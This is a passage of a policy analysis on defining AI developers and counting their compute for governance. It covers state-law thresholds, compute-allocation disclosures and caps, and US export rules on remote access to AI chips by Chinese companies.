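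Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating compute thresholds is enough, because it takes technical expertise that governments lack and a new number doesn't help if compute keeps losing its connection with capability. A defender of compute thresholds can answer that spending is an even worse indicator of risk. One company could spend $1 billion on models that turn out to be harmless, while another with better methods builds a dangerous one for a third of that and isn't covered by the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede a version of this objection, writing that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier.

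Companies could also avoid a company-level test by splitting themselves up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts can already deal with this, for example by holding owners responsible for a shell company or treating firms under common control as one. With so few firms at the frontier, they expect any attempt to be obvious. This is persuasive for crude cases, but courts usually apply such doctrines only once a dispute has begun, and the sample clause covers what "an individual or entity" spent, without mentioning affiliates. A laboratory that spent $1.8 billion, split equally between two companies, would fall outside the clause until a judge combined them. The affiliate clause in the state laws would avoid the need for a judge, at least where control is clear.

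The states have mixed the two approaches. Their laws cover a developer because of its model's compute, but some of the duties concern the company's wider conduct, such as its security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Four test cases

The state laws don't add up a company's compute across its models, so each case depends on which model the compute is counted toward and who counts as that model's developer. Lawmakers writing a per-developer limit would have to decide the same cases.

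Suppose a cloud company rents 100,000 chips to a rival, which uses them to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under all three laws, the compute counts toward the rival's model, and the rival is the developer because it initiated the training. The cloud company only supplied the machines, though none of the laws expressly exempts it. If the cloud company also controlled the rival, its revenue would count toward the rival's $500 million threshold, but its other compute would not count toward the rival's model. If a limit counted chips by owner instead, the rival's run would use up the cloud company's own limit, perversely giving the company a good reason to end the lease.

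If a parent company's two AI subsidiaries each train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, neither model passes the 10²⁶ threshold in these laws, and the parent's total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ doesn't count. The wording is clear on this in all three states. If one subsidiary instead trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it becomes a frontier developer, and the whole group's revenue determines whether it is a large one. The other subsidiary's compute still doesn't count. The parent might also be a developer if it ordered the run, since the laws don't define "initiated". A compute limit with an affiliate clause would count both subsidiaries' compute toward one total, and the parent would decide how to divide the allowed compute between them.

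The developer is harder to identify when a laboratory spins out a research firm. The laboratory might move its experimental work and 30,000 chips into a new company and keep 60% of the shares. The new company is an affiliate, but the laws add only its revenue to the laboratory's. Experiments that aren't part of training a frontier model don't count toward a total in any of the three states, before or after the spin-out. If the new company does reinforcement learning on the laboratory's model, it is unclear whether that work counts, because the laws count changes "the developer applies" to a model, and here a different company applies them. It is also unclear whether synthetic data that the new company produces for the laboratory counts.

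The laboratory might instead keep 20% of the shares and an exclusive right to everything the new company discovers. It is unclear in all three states whether that amounts to control. In New York and Illinois, an official could also argue that the two companies are acting in concert and so count as one person, which would add the new company's work on the laboratory's model to that model's compute total. California's SB 53 has no wording that supports this argument. If the new company itself became a large, privately held developer, it would at least have to disclose the connection in New York and Illinois, because its ownership statement must name anyone who held 5% or more during the previous five years. The evidence about leakage bears on how far companies would go to use such gaps.

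If two independent companies train one model together, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations each, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model in all three states. It is less clear who the developer is. The tests in California and New York depend on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company used 10²⁶ by itself. New York's broad definition of a person treats companies acting in concert as one person, so the two together used the whole amount and are the developer. Illinois has the same definition, but its wording about who used the compute is looser, so each company might also count as a developer separately. California's law doesn't settle the case unless the two set up a jointly owned company that does all the training, in which case that company is the developer.

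A limit per developer would also need a rule for dividing a joint training run. Suppose the limit is 100,000 chips, and companies A and B train a model together using 100,000 chips from A and 70,000 from B. If the rule counts only a company's own chips against its limit, both comply, and their 90-day run reaches 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70% more than A could manage alone under the limit. If the rule counts the whole run against each company, they can use at most 100,000 chips between them.

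A third possibility is to treat the joint venture as a new developer with its own limit. A could then hand its surplus 100,000 chips to the venture, and all 270,000 chips would stay in use, just as they would with no limit. An affiliate clause would prevent this if A controlled the venture. If A and B each owned half, whether the clause applied would depend on the meaning of "control", which none of the three states has defined.

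## How a developer's compute is counted

Once a law has defined which companies make up a developer, someone has to add up the computation their chips perform. A register of chips can't provide that total because it doesn't record the jobs the chips run. The count has to start from the companies' own records of those jobs, which an outsider then has to check.

In November 2026, Lifland proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. A week later, Larsen and Dean published a step-by-step method for these disclosures, which they shorten to VCAD. Their 15% cap on capabilities research would rely on this method.

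### From job logs to a published figure

The company first builds a database with an entry for every job it runs. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. The other fields depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; the jobs and AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
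| Serving customers (external inference) | Model; tokens; text of the exchange, with exceptions; whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Model; tokens; text, with exceptions; any AI research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model; tokens; text, with exceptions; the jobs it monitors |

The links between jobs let an auditor trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it, and from there to whatever launched the agent. The exceptions are jobs run under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the provider keeps no copy of what a user sends or receives. For these jobs, an auditor can see which model ran and how many tokens it handled, but not what the user was doing.

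The company then converts all chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The choice of conversion can change the result even if no job moves. Suppose a company serves customers from 100,000 H100s, which run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. It does its research on 100,000 other chips that match an H100 in 16-bit but run no faster in 8-bit. Research accounts for 50% of the company's compute if the unit is based on 16-bit performance, and 33% if it is based on 8-bit. Larsen and Dean propose that each company publish its conversion ratios.

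Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count any compute that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if the same work also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally for any of these. They admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, provided nobody can use the remaining compute to advance capabilities much.

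The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it classed as non-capabilities work. Larsen and Dean suggest sampling 30, drawn in proportion to the compute each one used. If capabilities research secretly made up 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96% of the time. At 5% the chance falls to 79%, but if the company kept this up for three months, at least one of the six samples taken in that time would almost certainly include a disguised project. These odds assume that the company describes its projects honestly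 and that readers can recognise capabilities research.

Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry a legal penalty. They would first put the disclosure in the safety plan that California's SB 53 already requires of large developers. That law's penalties are small for such companies, so they would move the disclosure as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. Executives might still lie, or employees might deceive them, but Larsen and Dean expect the duty to help because a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would check it themselves.

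The last step is the audit, which Lifland divides into two tasks. Auditors have to confirm that the company is using the compute they can see as it claims, and that it isn't using other compute they can't see. The second task requires an inventory of all the compute the developer uses, including what it rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use, as distinct from how much each company owns. Such estimates could reveal a large amount of hidden compute, but they are too imprecise to detect a small amount.

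### The example shares and the 15% cap

Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure with an imaginary company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research. The last two columns apply their percentages to developer A's 200,000 H100-equivalents.

| Use of compute | Before | After | A's chips before | A's chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 128,000 | 38,000 |
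| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% | 38,000 | 102,000 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 14,000 | 14,000 |

The second row counts toward capabilities, so capabilities work totals 66% before and 20% after. (Larsen and Dean give the 20% total, and the 1% follows from it.) Most of the freed compute goes to customers. The policy in the "after" column is milder than the 15% cap, which would require A to move another 10,000 chips out of capabilities work.

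The shares are examples rather than measurements, and the 15% is a policy choice. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from the cap is a rough estimate that depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself. They also argue that auditors could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them, but this is a judgement about how well additional safeguards would work rather than the result of a trial. They write that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

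The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of a company's whole fleet, A could report using 30,000 chips for capabilities research, exactly the 15% cap, while using 42,000, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the research compute alone, the excess would be only 1,800 chips. Lawmakers would have to specify which error they tolerate, and they might set the cap lower to leave a margin.

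### Minimum shares

The AI Futures Project's proposal of August 2026 instead sets minimum shares for other uses. At least 70% of a developer's compute must go to outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research or safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, which is 10,000 of A's chips, or a third of what the 15% cap allows.

The real restriction would be looser than this suggests. The AI Futures Project assumed in its estimates that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, bringing the effective share to 10%. The 70% and 25% are judgements, like the November figures. The group had spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and called them tentative.

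The two plans also require different work from auditors. Under VCAD, someone has to decide whether each research project advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project expected regulators to find this very difficult, since companies know more about their own research and much of it serves both safety and capabilities. It proposed instead that companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company would have little reason to use that compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and then share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

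Companies would keep their best algorithms and production code out of any experiment they had to publish, so the safety research might reveal less about the systems they actually run. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested a trial with a minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, and auditors could approve exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. The minimum would rise to 25% once the arrangement was advancing safety more than capabilities.

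A minimum also controls where the freed compute goes. With only a 15% cap, developer A could use the other 85% to serve customers and put no more compute into safety.

The two minimums must apply to the compute in use rather than to every chip a company has. They add up to 95%, so a company with 7% of its fleet idle could not otherwise meet them. In their example, Larsen and Dean include idle chips in the total. If their cap applied to that total, a company could raise its research allowance by keeping more chips idle.

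Setting the minimum share of compute for customers at 100% would stop frontier training. The AI Futures Project described this as a stopgap until a government had something better ready. Companies might generate training data and save it for later, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

The group also pointed out that any constant percentage, whether a minimum or a cap, causes most of its delay while AI systems are still relatively weak. Extra time would be worth more later, when the risks are greater and the systems could help with safety research. The group would therefore adjust the percentage as results came in from tests of the models' capabilities. Lifland calls a fixed rule, such as a 10% cap throughout, "unconditional" pacing, as opposed to rules that tighten or relax with the evidence.

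### A share of the fleet or a fixed amount

Under a percentage cap, the limit on research grows in proportion to the fleet. For A's present fleet, 15% is 30,000 chips, or 64.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. The table compares the 15% cap with a fixed limit of 64.8 million chip-hours as A buys more chips.

| A's fleet | Research chips under a 15% share | Research chips under the fixed limit | Fixed limit as a share of the fleet |
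|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 15% |
| 400,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| 853,000 | 128,000 | 30,000 | 3.5% |

In the last row, the percentage cap no longer holds A's capabilities research below the 128,000 chips A used before the cap began. If A's fleet doubled every year, it would reach that size in a little over two years. A would still have far fewer research chips than the 546,000 it would have had at the old 64%, so the cap delays growth in research compute without stopping it.

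The percentage cap also encourages expansion. To add one chip to its research, A has to buy nearly seven and use the rest for something else. If serving customers is profitable, A can use the other chips for that and recover their cost.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes as its first restriction a fixed, hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, to slow improvements in algorithms. The essay argues that better-known ideas, such as taxes on tokens, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training, would all have significant downsides.

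*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) went further and called for hard caps on the compute used to run models as well as to train them, to keep AI from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful. Both caps would need a standard way to measure and report total compute, and Aguirre would enforce them partly through security features in the chips. His proposal conflicts with the 2026 plans, which treat serving customers as the safe use for freed compute. Under his caps, A might not be free to move 64,000 more chips to serving customers.

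A fixed amount is more sensitive than a percentage cap to errors in converting between chips. If a new chip does the work of 2.5 H100s but the rule counts it as two, a company that does its research on the new chips gets 25% more compute than intended. Under a percentage cap, the same error cancels out if the company uses those chips for everything. A fixed amount also allows more research as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, A's 30,000 chips would do after one year what 90,000 do now. The gain would presumably be smaller if the limit slowed research on algorithms.

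### Disputes over what counts

Most rules for counting compute apply to a single model, because existing laws set their thresholds per model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) proposed seven principles for such counts. The first is to include all the compute used to develop a model, not only what went directly into the finished version. Counting all the compute a developer uses in a given period raises some of the same disputes and avoids others.

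Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024 that leave out the discarded versions and count only end-to-end training. Casper and colleagues argue that this would let developers omit much of their work, since trying alternatives is part of how they arrive at the final model. They concede that it is less clear how to treat basic research that a company later uses in a model. Under VCAD, neither question arises because failed runs and basic research on capabilities count in the period when they happen, whether or not they lead to a product.

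If the goal is to slow AI, there is another reason to count smaller experiments. Lifland argues that if a rule delays only the big training runs, companies will keep finding better methods through these experiments. The improvements would accumulate, and the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump in capability. Rivals might also steal the methods in the meantime.

The compute behind synthetic data, which one model produces for training another, is harder to count. Casper and colleagues include the compute used to generate it, as does recital 111 of the EU AI Act, and VCAD lists data generation as capabilities work. But a developer can also buy synthetic data generated on someone else's chips. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data. Casper and colleagues would count the purchase, using an estimate based on the market price of compute if the exact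 figure is unavailable. For example, if A bought $20 million of synthetic data and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, the purchase would count as up to about 10 million chip-hours, or 15% of what A may use for research in 90 days under its cap.

A developer could also pay people to write the data, which is expensive but uses no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a project below one threshold can still cross the other.

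Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the costs of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model it had learned from. They would add the larger model's compute to the count for the smaller one. If one large model teaches ten small ones, its compute appears in ten counts, which makes sense for judging each model but not for adding up a company's total. A developer-wide count includes the large model's training once, or not at all if the large model belongs to another company. In that case the developer is a paying customer, and the other company would log the compute used to generate the output as serving customers.

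Counts for a single model also need a rule for fine-tuning a model that someone else trained. Casper and colleagues would exempt the original training if anyone could download the model for free, since its capabilities are already widely available. They suggest an exception if the same developer released the model recently, for instance in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, finish it privately and count only the second part. A developer-wide count needs this exception less, because it includes the first part when that training takes place.

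The purpose of fine-tuning can also matter. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. They note that companies may present capabilities research as safety research, and would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. Larsen and Dean's definition has a similar effect, since it counts work that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. Both rules depend on someone's judgement of what a project achieves.

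The remaining dispute is over training on customers' conversations, which means the compute that produced them serves both customers and training. The AI Futures Project would forbid the practice. Larsen and Dean would allow it but count that compute toward capabilities, so their log records whether each exchange feeds into training. In their example, this compute makes up only 2% of the total before the shift and 1% after. But serving customers takes up more than half of the compute after the shift, so if the company trained on all of its customers' conversations, its capabilities share would rise from 20% to 71%. An auditor who missed this would report that the company was making good progress toward the cap when most of its compute was feeding capabilities research.

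### Whether companies could game the count

Leicht thinks compute limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they "seem fairly easy to game". He also doubts that politicians will wait for a refined method. If they become alarmed and nobody has a workable plan, he expects them to do something blunt, such as ordering companies to put all their compute into serving customers. He would prepare limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on the speed of progress itself, and use all three in sequence.

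Larsen and Dean accept much of this objection. They argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to cheat. The 6% estimate applies only with additional auditing measures. They worry most about misclassified research and work done on outside compute, and warn that both can happen without deliberate lying. Once one category has a limit, managers have a reason to describe borderline projects as something else. Casper and colleagues expect the same "creative compliance" wherever a threshold matters, and accept that any standard will leave some grey areas.

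Lifland replies that the alternatives need the same audit. Rules that require safeguards, approval before large training runs, or a wait before a company uses a new model in its own research all fail if the company can break them on chips that nobody monitors. He concludes that nearly every plan short of switching the chips off depends on knowing what compute a company has and what it does with it. His argument shows that moving to another kind of rule would not avoid the problem of hidden compute, but it leaves open whether auditors can solve that problem.

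Power records, chip deliveries and staff can all reveal a large hidden site to auditors. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. Misclassified research is harder to detect, because the people doing it may sincerely disagree with the auditor about its purpose. Leicht's objection is strongest here, and a low cap would strengthen it further because companies would gain more from each borderline case.

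A developer's log covers the jobs that the developer runs, so it may omit computation done by another company. If the developer buys finished data or answers from another company's model, the purchase may appear only as a payment. The seller would have a record of the computation and of who paid for it.

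## Rules that follow the customer across facilities

Compute providers keep such records for everyone who rents their chips. A government can therefore make each data centre report what it supplies, then add up the reports by customer. This combines a count per facility with a count per developer. The United States adopted a partial version of this on 19 November 2026. It applies to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes when they rent American AI chips abroad.

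US rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence, but the companies could apparently rent time on the same chips elsewhere. According to a post in the National Law Review (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres served Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop this. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027.

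### The trigger and whom it covers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' performance scores. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran. A firm registered in Singapore is therefore restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

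An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the trigger. By the National Law Review post's calculation, it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. As worded, the trigger depends on capacity rather than use, so renting 800 H100s for a week would exceed it, but renting 700 for a year would not.

At the rate assumed for developers A and B, 758 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's training required. They would draw about 1 MW, which is a tenth of the size at which the bureau's May 2025 guidance told exporters to look more closely, and too little for satellites to detect reliably. Officials therefore have to rely on companies' records to apply the trigger.

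A provider may exceed the 12 million threshold with the bureau's permission, which is decided case by case. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the rule lists no factors for these decisions. ByteDance and Alibaba had earlier applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in South-East Asia, and the bureau had returned their applications without acting on them.

### One customer at several sites

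Suppose a company based in Beijing rents 600 H100s (9.5 million TPP) at each of three data centres in other countries. In total, it rents 1,800 chips with 28.5 million TPP, more than twice the trigger. The table shows which arrangements would require a licence, and adds a case with two customers.

| What restricted companies rent | TPP that counts together | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s at each of three unlinked sites | 9.5 million at each site | No |
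| 600 at each of two linked sites, and 600 at an unlinked one | 19.0 million for the linked pair | Yes, for the pair |
| 600 at each of three linked sites | 28.5 million | Yes |
| 500 for each of two separate companies at one site | 7.9 million or 15.8 million | Unclear |

The text counts a customer's sites together only if they are linked. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), linked data centres are facilities whose physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Three sites that one provider runs as a single pool clearly meet this definition, but sites run by three unrelated providers probably don't, even if they all serve the same customer.

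The customer might also connect the sites itself, using training software that sends compressed updates over the internet. The rule covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so an official could argue that these sites are linked. But each provider would see only its own 600 chips and might not know that the other two sites were involved.

Lawyers disagree about whether the trigger in the last row applies to each restricted customer separately or to all of a provider's restricted customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as 12 million TPP for a single restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule leaves unclear whether a provider must add together the figures for separate restricted customers. The ultimate-parent test doesn't obviously answer this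 for two subsidiaries of one Chinese group either, because it determines which companies the rule covers, whereas the affiliate clauses in the state laws determine whose figures to add together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises the industry to comment on both the trigger and the method of adding up.

Staying below 12 million TPP at each site doesn't always avoid the need for a licence. A control from 2023 covers chips exported "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the bureau now reads those words to include a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. The Beijing company's 600 H100s at one of the three sites would exceed that share if the site had 1,000 in total, but not if it had 10,000.

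The biggest gap in Section 744.24 is that it doesn't cover chips that stay in American data centres, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. The Beijing company could therefore rent far more than 758 H100s in Virginia without triggering the new section, though ChinaTalk expects officials to address this. For the same reason, the United States would need a different law to limit an American developer's compute at home, even if it used the same method of counting.

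### The duty to ask

The bureau makes chip sellers do much of the checking. Before a sale, the seller must find out how the foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. The seller must keep this information and be able to give it to the bureau. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

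Even if a shipment needs no licence, the seller must warn the buyer to get one if the buyer later uses the chips to give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The ownership questions go further than the ultimate-parent test. According to the rule's introduction, they are meant to keep companies from escaping through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Chinese laboratory moved its research into a Singapore company and kept 20% of the shares, the screening ought to reveal the stake. It is less certain whether the new company would count as restricted. According to Holland & Knight, the rule appears to treat control, as well as ownership, as relevant to identifying the ultimate parent, which would help if the laboratory held few shares but made the decisions.

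The rule also covers some customers' customers. For example, a Singapore company with no Chinese owners might rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre to train a model for a company in Shanghai. If the chip seller knows this, it needs a licence. The same applies if the Singapore company only takes part in the training or provides finished models to the Shanghai company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that providers may have to renegotiate existing rental contracts, which may not give them the information they need to check this.

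These duties continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents 800 H100s to the Beijing company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, although the chips never leave the building. The owner or operator then needs a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips and to those with American headquarters.

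Providers that already served restricted companies got 90 days. Those that supply a "significant volume" of compute and want to continue must hold a licence, not just have applied for one, by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The transition clause doesn't define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million trigger. Whether providers can meet the deadline also depends on how fast the bureau works, and ChinaTalk describes its licensing as remarkably slow.

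### What compute providers can and cannot verify

The bureau had already begun to require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) that January, makes "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" a licence condition. The November rule extends such screening to data centres around the world.

A provider is well placed to do part of this work because it signs the contract, sends the bill, and knows how many chips each customer can use and for how long. The provider at developer A's rented third site could report 40,000 H100-equivalents under A's name. An official could then add these to the 160,000 at A's other two sites to get the full 200,000.

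But someone has to add up each customer's chips across facilities, because a provider doesn't know what its customer rents from competitors, and each chip seller has only its own records. For a limit per developer, every provider would have to report to the same office, use the same unit and identify customers by their ultimate parent. The office would then add up all sites, linked or not. Under this system, the Beijing company's three unlinked sites would count as 1,800 chips.

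Providers know much less about what their customers do with the chips. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capabilities research depends on that information. The November rule also depends on some of it, because the bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as those in online shops and social media. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The compute must be used only for recommender systems, and the exporter must report the arrangement.

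A short-video company could rent chips to recommend clips and then use them at night to train a language model. The provider would bill it the same amount, and software that classifies jobs by their power use and network traffic might miss the switch if the company disguised it. ChinaTalk considers the exemption one of the main ways the rule could fall short, because the exemption's effect depends on how the bureau interprets and checks it. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is probably ByteDance.

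An intermediary creates a similar problem. To apply the rule to the Singapore company that trains a model for Shanghai, the provider has to know who its customer is working for, and perhaps how many of the 1,000 chips the Shanghai job uses. The provider can ask the customer and include a right to audit in the contract. But if the customer lies, the provider has little information of its own to check the answer against.

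### The AI Diffusion Rule counted chips by place and owner

The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme of national totals that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 and later abandoned. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, as it was officially titled, required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement depending on the destination and the buyer.

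Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) summarises the allotments. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive chips without individual licences. For many other countries, the bureau would presume approval until the country reached its cap, and it would normally deny applications for the most sensitive countries. An exception for small amounts would let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without counting towards the caps.

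Large companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in any country not under an arms embargo. Those that received it had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. If developer A had this authorisation and the rule covered all 200,000 of its chips, it would have had to keep at least 150,000 within the group. It could have put up to 14,000 in any one other country, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place the remaining 50,000. Companies based outside the group could seek a narrower authorisation for specified places and amounts.

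These percentages restricted where A put its chips but not how many it had. If A doubled its fleet to 400,000, it could put 28,000 in a single country outside the group. The country caps did limit the number of chips, but a cap on Malaysia doesn't distinguish between chips that serve a Malaysian bank and chips that serve a Chinese laboratory. The Diffusion Rule also restricted AI models, which would have limited some rentals to Chinese customers, but it set the allotments by chip location and ownership.

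The two rules would treat the same data centre differently. Under the small-order exception, an independent owner in Malaysia could have imported 1,500 H100s in a year without a licence. The November rule requires a licence for every such shipment to five countries (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American company could therefore send 100,000 chips to its own site in Malaysia without that country-based licence, provided the exporter reports monthly. But the company would still need a licence under section 744.24 to let restricted customers use more than 758 H100s there.

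### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside these contracts knows exactly how much compute they cover. ChinaTalk estimated that remote access supplied roughly a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The share rises to a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third comes to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

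The estimates come from a model of China's total compute, together with Epoch AI's data on individual data centres. Analysts have to infer who many of the tenants are. By ChinaTalk's count, capacity at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam that probably have Chinese tenants grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor held about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so a wrong guess about who uses one of them could change the estimates considerably.

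ChinaTalk calls its figures "illustrative, not gospel". In April it estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. The lower November figure came from a new model, so it isn't evidence that renting declined. The rented pool is evidently large, but the estimate could easily be off by several hundred thousand chips.

ChinaTalk also estimated how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be a little over five months, assuming the relationship holds that far. About half of the spread in the results comes from uncertainty about the share the rule would stop, which depends on how many licences the bureau grants and how much compute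 reaches Chinese companies anyway. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model capabilities to be narrower than the gap in compute, because companies can learn from a rival's models or steal them.

### Legal authority and enforcement

The legal objection is that renting out compute is a service, while export law controls goods, software and technology. The bureau itself once took this view. It advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale concludes that the bureau may lack authority for some parts of the rule.

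The bureau partly answers this in its text by calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and attaching the licence to the hardware. A seller may not ship chips for a prohibited use, and an operator may not later transfer them to one. This argument is strongest for new shipments, where there is an export and the seller knows its purpose, and weaker for chips already installed, where the only "transfer" is a change in who logs in. If a court did not accept that as a transfer, the bureau could still restrict new chips, but providers could rent out much of what they already have.

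The bureau also claims that the 2023 control has always covered sites used mainly by Chinese companies, and advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deployments contestable, and the National Law Review post treats them as a retroactive ban. The bureau responds that the words "for an entity" were never limited to the company that receives the chips. That reading is possible, but many providers had evidently understood the law differently, and the bureau's earlier advice gave them reason to.

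The other major objection is that Commerce may not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts Commerce's commitment and points to chips already reaching Chinese companies through intermediaries. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of the data centre company Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

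The bureau can penalize evasion. Under the rule, countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions and tighter licensing, and foreign companies involved in it could lose access to American exports. Providers may also respond to official pressure before any penalty. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern. A lease of that size in the tenant's own name is the easiest kind to find. Several hundred chips rented through an intermediary would be much harder to trace, and the trigger is low enough that such rentals matter.

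## Limits on capability instead of compute

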